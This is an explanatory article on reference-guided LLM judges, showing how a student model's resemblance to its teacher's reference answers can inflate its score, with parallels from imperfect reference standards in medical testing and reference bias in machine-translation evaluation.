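# Reference-guided judges and the confusion of resemblance with quality

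## How a judge grades an answer against a reference

Reference-guided judging is a way to evaluate language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to a question or instruction. One model, the candidate, answers a question. A second model, the judge, reads that answer alongside a reference, which is another answer to the same question that the evaluator chose as a standard. The judge then returns a score or a verdict. Developers use these scores to rank models and to decide which training method works best.

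Grading with a judge model grew out of two older methods, human grading and automatic metrics. Human graders, or raters, can assess almost any kind of answer, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing because they only count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is also why they do badly on tasks like story writing, where good answers share few words. A judge model is meant to assess answers much as a rater would, at a cost closer to that of a metric.

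A judge that grades against a reference shares an old problem with reference-based metrics. A candidate can score well because of its quality, meaning how well it does what the task asks, or because it resembles the reference, which reflects its author's habits of content, style and format. Quality and resemblance usually go together, but they diverge most easily when the model that wrote the candidate learned from the reference's author.

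### One question, three procedures

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave a judge an arithmetic problem. Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at 20 dollars each, three copies of a history book at 30 dollars each and two copies of a philosophy book at 45 dollars each. How much does he pay? The right answer is 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 dollars. One candidate answers 115 dollars and another 295.

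A judge grading without a reference receives only the question and a single candidate answer, say the one that gave 295. Under Zheng and colleagues' prompt, it writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, based on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The prompt doesn't include the correct total, 280, so the judge has to work it out with a wrong total already in view, and it can fail. When Zheng and colleagues showed both wrong answers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without a reference, it multiplied correctly and wrote down 100 + 90 + 90, but put the total at 295 and marked the 295-dollar candidate as correct. Given the same question with no candidates in view, GPT-4 got 280.

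**Grading beside a reference.** Now the prompt also contains the answer 280, and the judge only has to notice that 295 is a different number. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the standard form of this procedure for question answering as

$$v = \mathrm{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate and v the verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The verdict concerns agreement with the reference that the evaluator supplied. Whether that reference is true is a separate matter, and the formula has no place for it.

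Some evaluators use a finer scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judge models with human graders, uses a metric in which the judge gives 0 for no alignment with the reference, 2 for partial alignment and 4 for an exact match. The judge rates each answer twice, with the order of the candidate and the reference switched. Each rating is divided by 4, and the score is the average of the two results. The 295-dollar answer should get 0 both times. A long answer that got a 4 in one order and a 2 in the other would score (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

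When a judge chooses between two candidate answers, it sees the question, the reference and both candidates. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to compare each candidate with the reference, correct any mistakes, and only then name a winner or declare a tie. Both bookstore answers are wrong, so a tie is the sensible verdict. Gu and colleagues describe a version with separate labels for "both good" and "both bad" ties, which suits this case better. A careless judge might still favour 295 because it is nearer to 280, although that doesn't make it a more useful answer.

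Judges also tend to favour whichever candidate comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same candidate won both times.

A judge's scores don't always match its choices between answers. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), warns that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when it sees them separately, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. A result from one procedure is therefore weak evidence of what another would show.

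### MT-Bench and the judge's own answer

Reference-guided judging in its current form goes back to MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. The benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. It became popular largely because its judge usually agreed with human raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of votes, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

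The judge graded mathematics poorly, as the bookstore sum shows, so Zheng and colleagues tried two fixes. In the simpler one, which they called the chain-of-thought judge, the judge had to solve the problem step by step before grading, with the candidates' answers still in the prompt. In many cases, its working repeated exactly the mistake in those answers.

The other fix was the reference-guided judge. GPT-4 first answers the question in a separate session, without seeing the candidate answers. The evaluator then pastes that answer into the judging prompt as the reference, and GPT-4 grades the candidates against it.

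Zheng and colleagues compared the prompts on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. The default prompt failed 14 times out of 20, the chain-of-thought prompt 6 times, and the reference-guided prompt 3 times. With only 20 judgments per prompt, the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be luck, but the drop from 14 is harder to attribute to chance.

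The reference in this procedure protects the judge from being misled by the candidate answers on problems it could already solve, but it gives the judge no new knowledge. If the judge can't solve a problem, the reference will be wrong too, and some of MT-Bench's references were wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later studied the same idea across 11 models and 21 tasks. Under ordinary prompting, how well a model answered questions was only weakly related to how well it judged other models' answers to them. When each judge used its own answer as the reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. The stronger correlation makes it easier to pick a good judge, since a model that answers well will probably grade well. But the method also makes the grades depend more on what the judge believes.

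Arena-Hard, a benchmark that draws its questions from real user conversations, also has the judge write its own answer and then compare both candidates with it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a single prompt for all of this, so the judge sees the candidates before writing its answer. This is closer to the chain-of-thought judge than to the two-stage procedure, and the same contamination seems possible.

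### Who writes the reference

For specialised work, evaluators often have human experts write the reference answer instead of the judge. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, the judge receives grading criteria and a reference answer from the instructor's case solution. The prompt also includes a reminder that some of the questions have no objectively correct answer, so for those the instructor's solution is one good answer among several.

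The reference answers in a question-answering dataset typically stay the same once the dataset is built. If a single annotator wrote a reference, it reflects how that annotator read the question and what they chose to mention. This hardly matters for a sum, but it matters a good deal for a request to explain inflation to a child, because another annotator would have picked a different example.

A stronger model is the cheapest source of references at scale. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to write references for 60,000 instructions at a total cost of about 40 US dollars. It also used GPT-4o to write references for 11 weaker judges, and measured how often each judge picked the answer that human annotators had preferred. With one basic prompt and no reference, the judges picked that answer 72.3% of the time on average.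 This rose to 73.3% with references the judges wrote themselves, and to 74.0% with GPT-4o's references used in the same way.

So far the author of the reference made little difference, but the instructions for using it made more. Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt that spelled out how to use the reference, and with GPT-4o's references it reached 79.1%. Their own prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so about five points came from the reference and the guidance on using it, and the rest of the gain came from better wording in general. The guidance has the judge check facts against the reference and consider how closely each candidate matches it, and it discourages content that goes beyond the reference. A judge that follows this guidance will therefore reward resemblance as a sign of quality.

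### Why evaluators use references

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle can take a long time to solve but anyone can check a completed grid in moments. A reference makes checking easier still, because the judge only has to compare the answer with the reference and no longer has to check it against the problem.

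Giving a judge the reference answer can make it much more accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an exploratory test on 500 pairs from HaluEval QA, a dataset in which each question has one correct answer. The test measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background knowledge on the question, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the last score comes from simple matching, since a correct answer in such a dataset repeats the reference.

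With summaries, however, a reference did not help the judge. On FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with factual errors marked, a judge given a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither. A judge given the article scored 0.769. Two faithful summaries can include different facts from the article, so a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence of an error.

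Evaluators also want their judges to agree with one another, because a ranking that changes with the choice of judge is of little use. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, providing a reference raised agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Agreement is weaker evidence of quality than accuracy, since judges that all rely on the same reference will also share its errors and biases. But accuracy rose too in this experiment, which makes the higher agreement more reassuring.

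### How evaluators report scores, and how students learn from teachers

Evaluators usually summarize pairwise judgments as a **win rate**, the share of comparisons that a model wins against one fixed opponent or, on average, against several. They also need a rule for ties, since a model with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties has a win rate of 60% if ties count as comparisons and 67% if they don't. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, the opponent is a fixed set of answers from GPT-4. The judge is free to prefer the candidate answer to the GPT-4 answer, so the GPT-4 answer is a competitor rather than a reference.

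To check a judge against raters, researchers often report **Cohen's kappa**, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if each grader gave the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that support second-language teaching, the best reference-guided judge agreed with the human verdicts 91.1% of the time, but its kappa was 0.746. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 65%, as happens when most answers deserve the same verdict.

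In **supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs**, developers collect answers to many instructions from a strong model, the teacher, and adjust a second model, the student, so that the teacher's words become more probable given the same instructions. The student learns the teacher's facts and phrasing together because the training doesn't distinguish between them.

**Preference optimisation** works from comparisons. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same instruction, a preferred one and a rejected one, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The quantity that training minimises is

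$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where x is the instruction, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities p, and a frozen copy of it from before training assigns p_0. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

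A reference-guided judge can choose the preferred answer for DPO training. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned their students on DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each student then wrote five answers to every instruction and compared them in all ten pairs, with DeepSeek-V3's answer in view as the reference. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for DPO. The students thus used DeepSeek-V3's answers twice, first as examples to copy and then as the standard for choosing among their own answers. For the final test, Shi and colleagues used benchmarks where OpenAI models compare the students' answers with GPT-4's, so DeepSeek-V3 did not supply the standard there.

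Other evaluations have had less distance between the two. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges that users had with OpenAI's ChatGPT. GPT-4, also from OpenAI, then graded the result, using references for some of the questions. The score on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model can quickly learn a style that GPT-4 prefers from a small set of good conversations, and that raters roughly share the preference. Some of the gain was surely real, since the original LLaMA had no training in conversation and often gave rambling or repetitive answers, but the scores alone don't show how much. Zheng and colleagues also raised the possibility that GPT-4 favoured its own answers, but could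 not settle it.

Suppose two developers start from the same model. One trains it on a teacher's answers, and the other trains it on answers from another source. A judge then grades both students against references written by the same teacher, and the teacher's student scores higher. Because the teacher wrote both the training answers and the references, the higher score could mean that the teacher was good and its student learned to do the tasks better, or that the student learned to sound like the references.

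## How resemblance can pass for quality when methods are compared

When a teacher's student outscores a rival on the teacher's own references, the case for suspecting imitation rests on four premises:

1. Of two equally good answers, the one closer to the reference scores higher.
2. Some training methods bring a model's answers closer to those of the reference's author than other methods do.
3. A difference in score between two methods therefore mixes a difference in quality with a difference in imitation.
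4. The imitation can count for enough to put the worse method first.

Some judges reward closeness because their instructions tell them to, as with the prompt that Shi and colleagues wrote. *AI University* (2025), which describes a learning assistant for engineering students, goes further, with one judge that chooses between a base model and a fine-tuned one only by how well each matches the professor's key terms, order of ideas and examples. Resemblance is a fair measure if the aim is an assistant that explains things the way the professor does, but it does not show that the fine-tuned model gives more accurate answers.

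Judges may also favor resemblance without being told to. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports on an exercise in which models set, answered and graded questions. One possible reason it gives for the unreliable grading is that the graders confused correct answers with answers that were similar in meaning. The report does not test this explanation. A proper test would change the reference while keeping the answer the same.

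Some training methods produce more imitation than others. Fine-tuning a model on a teacher's outputs can pass on even the teacher's mistakes, while rewarding it only for reaching the right answer doesn't push it toward anyone's wording.

Models with a common origin tend to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to that rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. This supports the premise only indirectly, because sharing a developer or an architecture is not the same as learning from a teacher's answers.

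### A simple model of the score

Suppose that the judge's score for an answer is

$$S = Q + wR + \varepsilon$$

where Q is the answer's quality, R is its resemblance to the reference, w is the credit the judge gives for each unit of resemblance, and ε is random noise. For two methods A and B, averaged over a set of questions, the difference in score is

$$S_A - S_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + w(R_A - R_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

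Over many questions the noise averages out, but the resemblance term stays the same size. If B gives the better answers, A will still come out ahead whenever

$$w(R_A - R_B) > Q_B - Q_A > 0$$

Suppose method A's answers deserve 6.8 out of 10 and method B's deserve 7.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, A's resemblance to the reference is 0.9 and B's is 0.3. If the judge adds one point for full resemblance, A scores 7.7 and B scores 7.5, so the worse method wins. The ranking flips once the bonus for full resemblance exceeds 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would only reduce the noise and make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

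A bias that is equal for every method does not change the ranking. If a lenient judge adds another point to every answer, A gets 8.7 and B gets 8.5, and the gap between them stays the same. The ranking is also unaffected if A and B resemble the reference equally, however large w is, because the resemblance term is then zero.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use the same distinction to study self-preference, where a judge scores its own outputs too high. For a single judge, their model comes down to

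$$S = \delta + \beta H + \gamma F + \varepsilon$$

where H is a human rating of the answer's quality, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how strongly its scores follow quality. F is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it didn't, so γ is the extra credit for its own work. Leniency cancels when an evaluator compares two models, and favouritism doesn't. In one of their illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, with no general leniency. Two answers of equal quality, 0.5, then get 0.65 if the judge wrote the answer and 0.40 if another model did. With those values, a rival's answer would have to be better by more than 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31, to outscore the judge's own.

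When a judge gives its own answers high marks, its scores alone can't show whether it favours its own writing or writes better answers. Likewise, a student model's high scores against its teacher's references can't show whether its answers are good or only resemble the teacher's. Separating these explanations requires human ratings.

Human ratings are expensive, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) fits a similar model using the average score from other judges instead. This works only if the other judges don't share the bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when they ignored the shared errors.

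In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) present evidence of a reversal in how two models rank. They gave a range of models 8,707 questions as both multiple choice and free text. They scored the multiple-choice answers against an answer key, while a judge marked the free-text answers without a reference, using its own beliefs as the standard. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

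The two forms of a question aren't equally hard, so some of that reversal could come from the format. But the pattern extended beyond this pair. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like the judge's own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

### An example with 100 questions

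Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions, each with one right answer, and uses a teacher's answers as references. The teacher is right on 80 of them. Student A learned from the teacher, and model B learned from another source. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the teacher's.

| | Student A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the teacher where the teacher is right (80 questions) | 75 | 70 |
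| Matches the teacher where the teacher is wrong (20 questions) | 15 | 1 |
| Gives the right answer where the teacher is wrong | 1 | 15 |
| **Score against the teacher** | **90** | **71** |
| **True number right** | **76** | **85** |

On the few remaining questions, A and B make mistakes of their own. B is actually ahead by 9 points, but the judge puts A ahead by 19.

Each score differs from the truth by a simple amount:

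$$\text{score} - \text{true number right} = \text{errors shared with the teacher} - \text{teacher's errors corrected}$$

For A this is 15 − 1, so its score is 14 points too high. For B it is 1 − 15, so its score is 14 points too low. Together these errors move the gap by 28 points, from 9 in B's favour to 19 in A's.

If the 15 errors A shares with the reference had been different wrong answers, A would still have beaten B, 75 to 71. The ranking is wrong mainly because the judge marks B's corrections as errors. An evaluator who looked only for copied mistakes would miss this.

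Raw agreement with the teacher is also a poor measure of resemblance, since two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Goel and colleagues adjust for this with a measure built like Cohen's kappa. Its chance agreement is the rate expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. If each of the 100 questions had four options, A and the teacher would agree on 62% by chance. They agree on 90%, so κ is 0.73. B and the teacher would agree on 69% by chance and agree on 71%, so κ is only 0.06. B therefore agrees with the teacher hardly more than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

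These numbers are invented, and they make B unusually independent. When A and the teacher are both wrong, they give the same answer 15 times out of 19 (79%), compared with 1 time out of 5 for B and the teacher. In Kim and colleagues' data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, and one pair of closely related Llama models agreed on 97%. A is therefore a believable student, but most real rivals would share more of the teacher's errors than B does, so real distortions should usually be smaller than 28 points.

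Kim and colleagues also ran a real version of this exercise, replacing HELM's official answers with those of one strong model and marking the other models against them. Models less accurate than that model scored too high because they got credit for mistakes they shared with it, and some from its developer gained a lot. More accurate models scored too low because they got no credit for being right where it was wrong.

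### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They evaluate a new test by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a bacterial culture. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. Both can be wrong if the reference standard misses disease or finds it in healthy patients. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call this imperfect gold standard bias and suggest the name "copper standard" for the worse reference standards.

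One of their examples is a study of whooping cough in 212 patients, of whom 27 had the disease. The traditional culture detected 8 cases. A genetic test detected 10, so its true sensitivity was 10/27, or 37%. But when the culture is used as the reference, the genetic test's sensitivity appears to be 62.5%, because it was positive in 5 of the 8 patients with a positive culture. The two tests tended to miss the same patients. If their misses had been unrelated, the genetic test would have detected only about 3 of those 8. It also detected 5 infections that the culture missed, and these are counted as false alarms, just as the judge counted B's corrections as errors.

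A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how much shared errors can matter. A reference test catches half of all cases and never raises a false alarm, and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients, it becomes

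$$0.8 + \frac{0.4\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{0.5} = 0.96$$

The fraction is the extra agreement that comes from the correlation, as a share of the cases that the reference test catches.

Shared errors raise agreement, but not always above the true accuracy. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, worked through a case where a test and its reference standard each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and moderately correlated errors. The test's measured sensitivity is below its true sensitivity when the disease is rare and above it when the disease is common. Similarly, a student's score on the 100 questions is too high only if the student shares more of the teacher's errors than it corrects.

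**Incorporation bias** occurs when the test being evaluated helps to decide the reference standard. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faults in shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly used the scans to make it. A model that writes the references and then competes as a candidate has the same advantage as the scans.

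The scans still did poorly. Worster and Carpenter point out that the bias could only have made the scans look more accurate, so the conclusion that they weren't very accurate still stood. An evaluator can reason the same way about a teacher's student. If the student loses to a rival even though the references favour the student, its answers are probably worse.

A student that learned from the teacher's outputs is a slightly different case, because its own answers never enter the reference. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, treat this kind of problem separately, as correlated errors from a shared source. They reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth in dental images. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI system received. If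 a lesion exists but doesn't show in the image, both the person and the system will miss it, and the study will count the system's answer as correct.

One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that compared it with specialists' readings of three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of reference explains only part of the drop, and how large a part is unknown.

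Hiding the AI system's output from the human reader would prevent incorporation bias, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden lesion. That requires a reference based on different information. For the same reason, hiding the candidates' names from a judge won't help if the references already contain the teacher's mistakes.

### When the argument fails

If a question has one checkable right answer, style and wording needn't affect the score. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers against references, includes a mathematics prompt instructing the judge to compare only the final results and ignore units, symbols and the form of the answer. This should bring the credit for stylistic resemblance close to zero. But the prompt also instructs the judge not to check the answer independently, so a wrong reference will usually produce a wrong verdict. The ranking was still reversed on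 the 100 questions, even though each had a single right answer.

The references also have to be correct. If they all are, there are no reference errors for a candidate to share or correct, and its score on such questions equals its true accuracy. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, showed the same for medical tests and found that standard formulas for correcting an imperfect reference do badly when the reference's errors are correlated with the test's.

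A few wrong references do limited harm. If a share e of them are wrong, each candidate's score can be off by at most e, and the gap between two candidates by at most 2e. The teacher in the example is wrong on 20% of questions, so the gap could be off by as much as 40 points. If only 2% of the references were wrong, the limit would be 4 points.

Results from image recognition fit this. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that about 6% of the labels in a standard ImageNet test set were wrong. Removing the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole set. But on the mislabelled images alone, NASNet, which matched the original labels best, fell from 1st to 29th when marked against corrected labels, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

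Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The corrected labels may also have favoured ResNet-18, for much the same reason that a teacher's references favour its student. The researchers used predictions from ResNet-50, a larger model of the same design, to propose the corrected labels, which people then checked.

On open-ended tasks, a judge can favor an answer for resembling the reference even when the reference is correct. Two explanations of inflation can be equally accurate and clear, but one may happen to share the reference's examples and layout. A judge that rewards closeness to the reference will prefer that one. The limit of 2e doesn't apply to this preference because it accounts only for wrong answers.

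Resemblance is a better guide to quality when the teacher is far better than every candidate. Most changes that make a weak model more like the teacher also make it better, and a weak model rarely corrects the teacher, so the judge has few good answers to mark wrong. Shared errors can still earn credit, as they did for the weaker models in Kim and colleagues' test, so the size of the gap between candidates matters too. Suppose the teacher is right on 95 questions out of 100. Shared errors and corrections can then move the gap between two candidates by at most 10 points. The ranking can't be reversed if the candidates are right on 40 and 60 questions, but it could be if they are right on 58 and 60.

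## Does changing only the reference change the score?

Grading the same answer against different references is the most direct test of whether resemblance raises the score. If the references are equally good, a consistent change in the score is reference bias, because the answer's quality hasn't changed. Machine translation suits this test well, since professional translators often produce several good versions of one sentence. Evaluators in that field also commonly show raters a reference translation instead of the original text, so the raters need to know only one language.

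### One translation, four references

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had raters grade 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Four teams of professionals had already translated the same sentences into English, which gave four references. Twenty native English speakers worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Each rater estimated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Five more raters, who knew both languages, graded the translations against the Chinese.

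One machine translation reads "But all this is beyond the control of you." It is clumsy, but the meaning is clear. Its average score depended heavily on the reference beside it:

| Reference | Average score |
|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

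Fomicheva and Specia regard all four references as carrying the same message. That is debatable for "not everything is up to you", which, unlike the machine translation, leaves the listener some choice. The raters' task was to compare meanings, so a low score against that reference could have been correct. Either way, the developer of the translation system loses points because one translator phrased the sentence differently from another.

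Across all 100 sentences, the four groups gave average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Each group consisted of different people, so some of the gap could come from differences in how strictly they rated. Fomicheva and Specia therefore measured agreement between pairs of raters, using a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was .373 for pairs who saw the same reference, .330 for pairs who saw different ones, and .336 for pairs of bilingual raters. Agreement was low in every case, so most of the disagreement came from the raters themselves, and the difference in references added a little.

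Fomicheva and Specia picked the 100 sentences where the machine translation's similarity to each of the four references varied most, according to an automatic measure of shared words. This probably made the effect larger than it would be for sentences picked at random.

The group averages also fit the premise less well than the example does. The reference with the lowest BLEU score, 0.106, produced the highest average rating, 2.74, while a reference with nearly the highest BLEU score of the four, 0.165, produced the lowest rating, 1.98. If closeness in wording raised scores, the references that shared the most words with the machine translations should have produced the highest ratings, so something other than shared words must have driven these averages.

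### A reanalysis that found no bias

A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, examined the data and code behind this result and concluded that they contained no evidence of reference bias. Most of their criticism concerns the margins of error around the average kappas.

Fomicheva and Specia estimated those margins by repeatedly drawing random pairs of raters and recalculating the average agreement. This resembles the bootstrap, a standard method in which a researcher draws a sample as large as the original, with replacement, so the same item can appear more than once. The researcher repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

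Ma and colleagues found that the code departed from the method in several ways. There were 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones, but the code drew only 20 at a time, without replacement, and did so only 50 times. It also reported intervals as covering 99% of the results when they covered much less. Correcting only this last error made the two intervals overlap, even at 95%. They still overlapped after Ma and colleagues fixed all the errors.

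They also objected to averaging the kappas at all. When they compared individual pairs of raters, they found a significant difference in 13% of comparisons between a pair who shared a reference and a pair who used different references, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs who each shared a reference.

These corrections undo the claim of a strong, statistically secure bias in agreement, but they don't rule out the bias. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant. Comparing single pairs is also a weak test, because a kappa based on 100 sentences is noisy.

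Ma and colleagues' argument about the average scores is less convincing. They argue that differences between raters could explain the whole 0.76-point gap between the highest and lowest groups, because five raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 points. But the 0.76 is a gap between averages of five raters, which should vary much less than individual scores. Across the four groups, the gap between the strictest and most lenient rater averaged 0.77. If raters who vary that much were split at random into four groups of five, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3, less than half the actual gap. This is a rough calculation, and Fomicheva and Specia do not report assigning raters to groups at random, but it suggests that the reference did affect the scores.

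Ma and colleagues also ran their own test, in which crowd workers rated the same 100 translations, along with 70 from English into Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers saw an ordinary reference in one round and a corrected version of the machine translation in the other. Professional translators made the corrections using the source text, without seeing the ordinary reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where something was wrong, so a good translation wouldn't lose points for unusual wording.

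If raters reward resemblance to the reference, some poor translations should score well when shown with the ordinary reference but badly when shown with their own corrected versions, and some good translations should do the reverse. Ma and colleagues found very few cases of either. The two sets of ratings correlated at .885 for Chinese to English and .854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, calculated from the ordinary reference, correlated at only .399 and .588 with the ratings made using the corrected versions.

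One good translation in each set did lose points because of the reference. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", the machine translation was "Un hombre sencillo" and the reference was "Un hombre sincero". Both are acceptable, but "sencillo" suggests a simple man and "sincero" a sincere one. Ma and colleagues thought single cases like these were too little evidence of a significant problem.

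Ma and colleagues' ratings are more reliable than the earlier ones, with at least 15 per translation after checks that removed careless workers, but their measure of bias is less sensitive. When translations range from terrible to excellent, differences in quality will produce a high correlation between the two sets of ratings even if the reference changes some scores. A correlation of .885 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and part of that could come from the reference. Ma and colleagues judged the reference's effect from scatter plots and did not estimate how many points resemblance added, or whether it could change the order of two systems. Their test is good evidence that raters are much less biased than BLEU, but it can't rule out a bias large enough to affect a comparison between two systems of similar quality.

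Later papers don't always report this result accurately. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, cite the study as further support for reference bias among raters. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, correctly report that it found no significant bias.

### Rating beside the source or the reference

A larger study gives better evidence on whether raters reward closeness itself. In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) used nine systems' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks, in two language pairs. Linguists had rated every translation both against the source and against a reference. Bentivogli and colleagues compared those ratings with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference.

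Translations further from the reference got lower ratings, and this relationship was stronger when raters saw the reference than when they saw the source. For Dutch to German, the correlation between ratings and distance from the reference was −.358 when raters saw the reference and −.192 when they saw the source. The correlations for Romanian to Italian were similar, at −.357 and −.214.

The pattern reversed when Bentivogli and colleagues measured distance from corrected versions that professional translators had made from the source. For Dutch to German, ratings made beside the reference had a correlation of −.449 with this distance, compared with −.547 for ratings made beside the source. So seeing the reference shifted ratings toward its wording and away from what translators thought needed fixing. This supports the premise more directly than the disputed kappas do, although correlations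 don't show how many points a translation gained or lost.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, describes two ways reference bias could affect a score. A translation may gain points because it happens to resemble the reference, or a correct translation may lose points because it doesn't. Either could distort a comparison between machine and human translators.

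Toral suspected that this had happened in 2019 at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. Raters there compared German-to-English translations with a reference and scored Facebook's system about as highly as a second human translation. But the system's output was much closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 35.9 against 21.9 for the human translation. Toral then asked two professional translators to rank the translations of 317 sentences with the German text in view. One preferred the second human translation in 46% of cases and the machine's in 34%. The other preferred the human translation in 57% and the machine's in 35%.

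Both translators also preferred that human translation to the reference, so it probably didn't lose points at WMT for being worse. But Toral changed more than the reference, since the new raters also saw more of the surrounding text and most were professionals. A third rater, who wasn't a translator, preferred the machine's version to the second human translation by 66% to 19%. Reference bias is plausibly part of the explanation, but the raters' expertise clearly mattered too.

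### Automatic metrics and judge models

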